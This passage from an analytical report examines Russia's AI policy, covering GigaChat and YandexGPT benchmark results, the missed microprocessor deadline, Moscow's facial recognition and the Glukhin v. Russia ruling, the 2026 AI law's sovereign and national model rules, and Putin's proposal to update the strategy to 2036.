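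Even so, GigaChat is only partly home-grown. The web text in its training data is about 64% English and 26% Russian, according to *GigaChat Family*. Much of the programming code comes from an international open dataset, and the supercomputers run on Nvidia chips.

### How good the models are

GigaChat has done best on Russian-language tests. *GigaChat Family* reports a score of 0.670 for GigaChat 2 MAX on MERA, a Russian benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.682, DeepSeek V3 0.677 and GPT-4o 0.642, so in early 2025 Sberbank's model was close to the foreign models the company chose for comparison. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, his newsletter on AI research, found the MERA results believable but doubted some others. He thought it improbable that the coding score could jump from 0.378 for an open GigaChat model to 0.871 for the closed MAX. A larger model should do much better than a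 small one, so the jump alone is weak evidence of anything wrong. A version of Qwen that the paper groups with the small GigaChat models scored 0.854 on the same test, which is more telling.

Sberbank has since lost ground on MERA. It advertised a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra as first on the benchmark, but MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) lists the next version, submitted in March 2026, in 22nd place, with a score of 0.712. That version did relatively well on quiz questions and school exams and poorly on several reasoning tasks. By the developers' own figures, the base model of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scores 85.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 88.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has a third fewer parameters.

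Yandex reports better results for a smaller product, Alice AI LLM Flash, which beat GPT-5.4 mini in 56% of comparisons on business tasks and 73% of those on dialogue, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026). Yandex chose the tasks and the opponent, which is a small model in OpenAI's range. Still, many customers need a model that handles Russian documents well and cheaply. CNews also reports, in an article on work at ITMO University in St Petersburg, that Russian models outperform foreign ones on some tasks that depend on knowledge (*Ограничение данных для российских моделей приведет к потере их конкурентного преимущества*, 2026).

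Gref and Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, both acknowledged in September 2026 that Russia lags behind China and the United States in AI (BFM.ru, *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США*, 2026). Two months later, Sberbank released GigaChat 4 with open weights. The bank says the model can plan and carry out long tasks for several hours without help, as leading foreign models already do (CNews, *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4*, 2026).

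### The microprocessor deadline

Russia missed the 2019 strategy's 2024 deadline for Russian microprocessors to match global ones. In November 2026, Reuters reported that Russia still produced no advanced chips. bne IntelliNews expects AI accelerators from the Russian designer Baikal in about 2029 or 2030 and says they already lag behind Nvidia's latest products. The accelerators would therefore arrive at about the time projected in the strategy for wide use of Russian processors, and would still not match global ones.

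Gateway House points to a Russian neuromorphic chip, which imitates how nerve cells signal, as a sign of progress. Such chips can save energy on narrow tasks like recognising images, but developers do not train large language models on them. Sanctions explain much of the failure to meet the deadline, since the drafters had assumed access to foreign factories, but the deadline was also very tight to begin with.

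### Facts and definitions

Russian officials describe all this as a success. Sergey Boyarsky, chair of the State Duma's information policy committee, says that China, the United States and Russia are the three countries in the AI race. Putin has likewise said that Russia is one of three countries able to develop their own models for sensitive uses such as government and defence. GigaChat is some evidence for the claim, but France's Mistral also trains its own models, so the count of three is hard to defend.

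Officials can also cite adoption. In 2024 the government began surveying organisations and public authorities to measure progress towards the strategy's targets. Preliminary results from HSE, a Moscow university, show that more than 30% of regional executive bodies use AI in the leading regions, which include the Moscow Region and two oil- and gas-producing districts. Use in the other regions is presumably lower. The survey counts an agency with one chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its services around AI, so it measures how far AI has spread better than what AI achieves.

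Kiselev and bne IntelliNews both see a widening gap but explain it differently. bne IntelliNews stresses chips, electricity and money. Kiselev also blames the war, sanctions and emigration, but argues that the deeper cause is weak property rights and courts that cannot protect entrepreneurs from the state. He recalls the historian Loren Graham telling Russian officials and executives in 2016, "You want the milk without the cow." The timing supports Kiselev's argument, since Russia already had far fewer AI start-ups than China before the 2022 sanctions, and its stock market was small relative to its economy in 2020. If he is right, ending sanctions would restore Russia's access to processors but bring back few founders.

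Gateway House takes a more favourable view of the same years. It argues that the sector should have collapsed after 2022 but did not, and that sanctions brought self-reliance. Its main examples are GigaChat and YandexGPT. GigaChat is a fair example, but YandexGPT is a weaker one because Yandex has based recent models on Qwen. The sector could also have avoided collapse and still fallen further behind.

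Some of these disputes are factual. Outsiders can check whether a model inherits Qwen's weights, as Novaya Gazeta Europe tried to do, and benchmarks can settle much of the argument about quality. Other disputes depend on what counts as sovereign. bne IntelliNews calls GigaChat the only technically sovereign Russian model. But according to UNITED24 Media, several business associations said no Russian model met the draft AI law's criteria for sovereignty, because most developers rely on foreign components and open datasets. Both claims can be right, because bne IntelliNews is judging the model's weights while the associations are considering everything used to produce them.

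The strategy's revised principle of technological sovereignty requires domestic hardware and software only in the long run, so a Russian model built on Qwen does not breach it today. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, cannot take back weights that Yandex has already downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones. Yandex would then have to pay for training from scratch or fall behind.

### Facial recognition in Moscow

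The first principle in paragraph 19 protects human rights, and facial recognition in Moscow is a good test of it. The city's cameras use software from the Russian company NtechLab to match faces against police databases, and the metro has a separate system, Sfera. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026), about a third of Russia's one million surveillance cameras can recognise faces, and AI video surveillance has helped solve 70% of criminal cases in Moscow. The institute also reports that police have used Sfera to detain journalists.

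In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who faced prison. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 rubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the police had used facial recognition to find him.

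In *Glukhin v. Russia*, on 4 July 2023, the judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. Glukhin could not prove directly that the police had used facial recognition, but the judges accepted that they had, because nothing else explained how quickly the police found him and the government had implicitly acknowledged it. The judges considered live facial recognition especially intrusive, and held that using it to find and arrest a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society.

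The judgment had little effect in Russia. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022, and the country ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September. The Court kept jurisdiction over earlier events, but under a Russian law of June 2022, the authorities do not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022.

Glukhin's arrest came six weeks before Decree No. 490, so it could not have breached the strategy. The continued growth of the camera network since then is a more serious problem, and the network is expected to reach five million cameras by 2030. Paragraph 19 of the strategy protects only the rights that Russian and international law already guarantee. When Russia left the Convention, people in Moscow therefore lost their strongest legal argument against the cameras without any change to the strategy.

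## The 2026 AI law and the proposed strategy to 2036

Russia regulated AI through soft law and temporary legal experiments until 26 July 2026, when Putin signed the country's first permanent law on AI. The law turns technological sovereignty into detailed conditions for developers but contains few rules to protect people affected by AI systems. Four months later, Putin proposed updating the strategy.

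### Soft law, experiments and a national plan

The alliance of large companies that formed in November 2019 drafted a voluntary AI ethics code for civilian uses, and the first organisations signed it in October 2021. Under the code, nobody should hand a responsible moral choice to an AI system, and a person or company must always answer for the consequences of what it does. Paragraph 51.10 of the 2024 revision contains almost the same rule, so the companies' voluntary commitment became presidential guidance for lawmakers.

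Unlike the code, Russia's experimental legal regimes are binding, but only within each experiment. A federal law of April 2020 set up a five-year AI experiment in Moscow, which began that July. A second law, of July 2020, lets the government relax particular rules for approved companies, such as those testing driverless vehicles. In 2024 parliament amended that law to require participants to insure against harm from their AI systems. Liability is easier to regulate within an experiment because it is clear which company is responsible and where its system operates.

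In August 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development drafted a concept for regulating AI until 2030, again with the companies' alliance. www1.ru reported that it contained principles but no specific proposals for legislation. Most of the principles, such as technological sovereignty, respect for free will and a ban on causing harm, resembled those already in the strategy. The concept also included a warning against "anthropomorphization", or treating software as if it were a person, which is not in either of the strategy's lists.

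In November 2025 Putin told the government and the Presidential Administration to create a headquarters for the AI industry and prepare a national plan. According to a note by the law firm KKMP, *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), Putin thought the government's existing analytical centre lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry. The headquarters took the form of a presidential commission, which Putin created by decree on 26 February 2026. TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* lists coordinating federal and regional authorities with the central bank among its tasks. The commission also works on foundation models, computing capacity, electronic components and the electricity supply for data centres.

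At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, Putin ordered a national plan to bring AI into all key sectors by 2030, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). He also told the government to design a way to fund the industry with money from the state, private companies and state corporations, and to draw on the defence sector. Ministers must regularly report in public on their use of AI and demonstrate specific systems. This is better than counting completed activities, but ministries will naturally choose to show systems that work.

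Putin also demanded that Russian developers complete every stage of building and training foundation models without foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). The law he signed three months later is less strict.

### From the March draft to the July law

The first draft appeared in March 2026 and covered the whole AI market. According to the law firm Denuo's analysis, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it contained a ban on cross-border AI solutions, a category of "trusted models", and rules on liability and on copyright in works made with AI. The draft also required labels on AI-generated content.

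Business associations objected to the draft's criteria for sovereignty, which they said no Russian model met. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which advises on private law, said that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. Denuo reports that the drafters later dropped the provisions on copyright in AI-made works, including originality as a criterion for protection.

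The bill still included the trusted category in May. www1.ru (2026), citing Kommersant, reported that a model would count as trusted only once it was on a special register, under a procedure set by the government. Owners and operators would be responsible for the information security of their models. Sovereign and national models, the two categories of Russian model that remain in the final law, could be trained on state data if two security agencies, the FSB and FSTEC, agreed.

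By June the drafters had cut the bill to 13 articles on 13 pages, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*. They had removed compulsory labelling and left copyright, liability, data centres and cross-border models to later rules. The final law, however, includes a copyright exception for AI training.

The new law drops the trusted category, but officials still have to apply it because the strategy makes trusted technologies compulsory in some areas. There was a reasonable case for dropping it, since no large model could meet the strategy's definition.

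Removing the liability rules is harder to justify. Since the 2024 revision, paragraph 19 of the strategy has called for liability that matches the harm done, and the bill was the obvious place for it. Someone injured by a faulty AI system must still rely on the Civil Code's general rules, which do not settle how the developer, operator and user should share the cost.

The State Duma, parliament's lower house, passed the bill on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Putin signed it into law as Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

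### What the law covers

The law defines AI in general but regulates only large foundation models. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that such a model must have at least 1 billion parameters, serve as a basis for creating other software, and suit many tasks. It must also perform intellectual tasks about as well as people or better.

The parameter count is the easiest of these criteria to check, and it excludes few of the language models that companies now use, which Denuo says have at least 3 billion parameters. The other criteria exclude far more systems. According to Denuo, the law does not cover recommendation systems, computer vision or other specialised programs. It also seems not to cover the facial recognition software in Moscow's metro, and it would not cover a conventional program for scoring loan applications. These narrow systems can seriously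 affect individuals, but the law leaves them to other legislation.

A company that modifies someone else's foundation model also counts as a developer, according to Pepeliaev Group. But the law's main duties, including its strictest safety rules, apply only to developers of sovereign and national models, which the state favours. These developers must take measures to secure their models, write rules for operating them, and keep technical documentation that lets others assess the models' safety. A company can avoid these duties by not applying for either status, even if its model is badly secured.

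### Sovereign and national models

The table sets out the conditions as Denuo and Pepeliaev Group describe them.

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A legal entity under Russian control | The same |
| Work on the model | The developer carries it out at every stage | The developer determines and changes the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | The developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training and the initial weights | Allowed under an open-source licence, including whole foundation models |
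| Answering users and storing data | In data centres in Russia that Russian entities own | The same |
| Content | Consistent with Russian law and traditional Russian spiritual and moral values | The same |

A company is under Russian control if the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality has more than 50% of the votes, directly or through other companies. A foreign partner can therefore own a large minority stake. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) puts the threshold at 50% or more of the capital, which would also allow an equal joint venture. Denuo and Pepeliaev Group both specify more than half of the votes, and their version is probably safer to rely on.

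The national status addresses much of the business associations' complaint. A company that starts from Qwen or DeepSeek can qualify if the licence is open and the company controls the essential characteristics, which the government has not yet listed. A developer may have to retrain a foreign model heavily if the list includes the trained weights, but light changes may be enough if it covers only the design of the finished product.

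The requirements for sovereign status remain demanding, and lawyers describe them differently. Thotahewage and Tarasenko say that a Russian developer must produce all the components. On that reading, GigaChat's use of an international open dataset could disqualify it. Pepeliaev Group says that the developer must do the work and be able to repeat it. Sberbank could plausibly do that with data from elsewhere.

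The rule on data centres covers answering users and storing data, so it appears to allow training abroad. The rule is hard to reconcile with Putin's recent decree on the use of data centres abroad. A company that moved its chatbot to Kazakhstan to protect it from drones would lose the status.

The test of values will probably cause the most argument. A presidential decree of November 2022 lists traditional Russian values, among them human dignity, patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The government must decide how to test a model against these values. Inspectors could ask a fixed set of questions, but a language model may answer a reworded question differently, and developers could train for the test. The list also includes human rights and freedoms, so in principle an inspector could fail a model for advising officials to ignore them, though the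 procedure will probably give them less weight than patriotism.

### State support and reserved uses

Developers of sovereign and national models can receive money, property, guarantees and information from the state, on terms the government will set. They can also be given access to data in government systems. The copyright exception lets them train on protected works without the owners' consent if they obtained a copy lawfully, or if the work is publicly available without technical barriers. Denuo reads the law as requiring no payment. For some developers, this exception may be worth more than a subsidy. Developers may not bypass a paywall, and personal data law still applies to anything they find in open sources.

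The exception covers only sovereign and national models, but a developer has to train a model before it can apply for either status. As lawyers summarise it, the law does not make clear what happens to a company that trains on protected books and then fails the values test. A start-up with little money for lawsuits might reasonably wait for the government to clarify this.

The government may also specify cases in which organisations must use sovereign or national models. The explanatory note mentions sensitive areas such as state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list may be broader. They also stress that the law does not ban foreign models, although sending personal data to one may count as a cross-border transfer, which the organisation must report to the regulator.

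Systems that already use other models are exempt from any such requirement until 1 September 2032, provided the models are in operation by 1 March 2027 and the data stays in Russia. The exemption spares agencies from replacing working systems at short notice. It also gives them a reason to install a foreign open-weight model before March 2027 and keep it for five and a half years.

### Dates and labels

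sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) and the other law firms give these dates:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | General and organisational provisions |
| 1 March 2027 | Sovereign and national status, developers' duties, the power to reserve uses, the copyright exception, notices to users and labelling |
| 1 September 2032 | End of the exemption for existing systems |

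Reports on labelling differ mainly because the rule changed during drafting. The March draft made labels compulsory, but the final law lets the user decide whether to add one. All four law firms that analysed the adopted text agree on this. Providers of large foundation models must let users add a warning to audio or visual material. Websites and apps where people post content must offer a similar function if they have more than 500,000 Russian users a day and meet some other conditions.

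A voluntary label helps an honest advertiser or journalist, but someone who fakes a video of a politician won't use it. The law's compulsory notices to users cover who owns the generated content and how they may use it, so they don't help a viewer tell whether a recording is real.

### Which principles became law

The new law has its own principles for regulating AI, and sl.legal summarises its objectives as state support, safety together with technological independence, and the competitiveness of Russian products. The law's detailed provisions reflect the principles in paragraphs 19 and 51.10 of the strategy to very different degrees.

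| Principle in the strategy | Counterpart in the law |
|---|---|
| Technological sovereignty | Binding conditions for both statuses, and a power to reserve uses |
| Security | Binding duties, but only for developers of sovereign and national models |
| Transparency | Documentation for models with either status, notices about rights in content, and optional labels |
| Risk-based approach | Possible restrictions for sensitive uses, but based on a model's origin |
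| Responsibility, and liability matched to harm | A general statement that violators are liable, with no penalties yet |
| Human rights | The safety of individuals, as an aim in the explanatory note |
| Non-discrimination, human autonomy and reliable source data | No specific duty that the law firms mention |

A risk-based law would set stricter tests for an AI system that helps diagnose cancer than for one that writes advertisements. This law instead lets the government require hospitals to use a Russian model. Using a Russian model reduces some risks, such as a foreign supplier cutting off service, but it can misread a scan as easily as a foreign one.

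The table omits support for competition because the law could both help and hurt it. National status makes state support available to firms that can't afford to train a model from scratch. But only a few large companies are likely to meet the conditions for sovereign status, and reserved uses could guarantee them customers.

### The case for a light law

At the April meeting, Putin said that regulation should stimulate innovation, not hold it back. Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko said the bill was meant to give Russian AI priority support and speed up its use in key sectors. After Putin signed the law, Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) quoted Grigorenko as saying that the government wanted to distinguish Russian AI to encourage its use in critically important fields.

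The government's argument has merit. Russian developers are short of chips and money, and a small company could spend much of its budget complying with rules that the next generation of models makes obsolete. The codification council's objections also show how much damage a hurried chapter on copyright could do.

But those objections were to bad drafting, which the drafters could have corrected. On liability, parliament had already shown with its insurance requirement that it could make companies prepare to compensate people without stopping their work. The law is also light only in places. It makes developers prove who owns them, where their data centres are and that their models meet its moral standards, but it omits the rules that would help people harmed by a model.

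It may also become heavier. The government will decide how developers obtain each status, how inspectors test values, who gets state data and which uses to reserve. Kiselev argues that technological stagnation follows when a small circle holds political power, and the amount of discretion left to officials gives his argument some support. An investor can't judge the value of sovereign status without knowing which customers will have to buy sovereign models, and a well-connected company may find out first. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first detailed rules in autumn 2026. A draft government resolution would make the Ministry of Digital Development the main regulator.

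### The November speech and the year 2036

On 26 November 2026, at Sberbank's annual AI conference in Moscow, Putin proposed updating the strategy and approving a national action plan. He had first ordered a national plan at the previous year's conference, so the plan had evidently taken longer than he wanted.

Decree No. 490 approved the current strategy for the period to 2030, and Decree No. 124 set its targets for that year, but news reports give its end date as 2036. Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes Putin as proposing to update a strategy "рассчитанную до 2036 года" (designed to run to 2036). *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, also describes the strategy as running through 2036. None of the reports cites a later decree that moved the date.

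Putin's phrase could describe either the existing strategy or the updated one, so it does not prove that an extension is already in force. More likely, 2036 is the proposed new end date, which matches Putin's May 2024 decree on national development goals, covering the period to 2030 and then to 2036.

Putin also said that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority, and that people and autonomous systems must work well together. In 2019 he argued that whoever had a monopoly in AI would rule the world. The new view is convenient for a country whose models are behind the leading ones, but it has some merit. A hospital gains little from the best model if its records are on paper, and a cheaper model in a well-run hospital may do more good. The argument is weaker for tasks such as finding software flaws, where a slightly better model can find ones a rival missed.

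According to Sputnik, he also warned that the costs of the largest models keep rising, that their commercial success is not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects face risks. Sberbank, his host, is both a bank and the developer of Russia's largest language model.

Even so, Putin wants Russia to keep building its own models. Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists four measures:

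- digitising more reliable data for training Russian models;
- adding a settings page to every mobile operating system used in Russia, where people can choose an AI model or agent, including Russian ones;
- creating conditions for Russian models to spread faster, so that investment in them pays off;
- using AI more widely in research and in national technology projects.

The settings page, the most concrete of these, could help Yandex and Sberbank reach people who never change the assistant on their phone, but Apple and Google would have to cooperate. Putin also proposed partnerships between the state and private investors to build data centres and connect them to the grid quickly, and called for large and small nuclear plants to power AI.

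Putin gave two reasons for wanting domestic models. The first was that nobody abroad should be able to press a button and make everything stop working. This is a danger for firms that buy access to closed Western models, but much less of one for firms that run downloaded weights on their own servers. The second was that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of users. The law's national status is in tension with that concern, because it lets a company start from a model whose behaviour Chinese developers have already shaped. Further training can change how the model answers questions about history or the family, but it is much harder to find every assumption that remains in it.

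Putin said regulation should protect the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses without excessive bans, and that trying to block technologies could not work. But he wanted some limits on AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks for people, such as ordering goods or making payments. Luan reports that Putin proposed defining which operations an agent may not perform without human control and participation.

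Such a list could be more practical than the sweeping ban in paragraph 51.10 on delegating decisions that affect life or health. For instance, a bank could program its agent to wait for an employee's approval before making any large transfer. But an employee who approves hundreds of transfers a day may not be properly checking any of them. The rule would need to specify how much information and time the employee must have, as well as requiring their approval.
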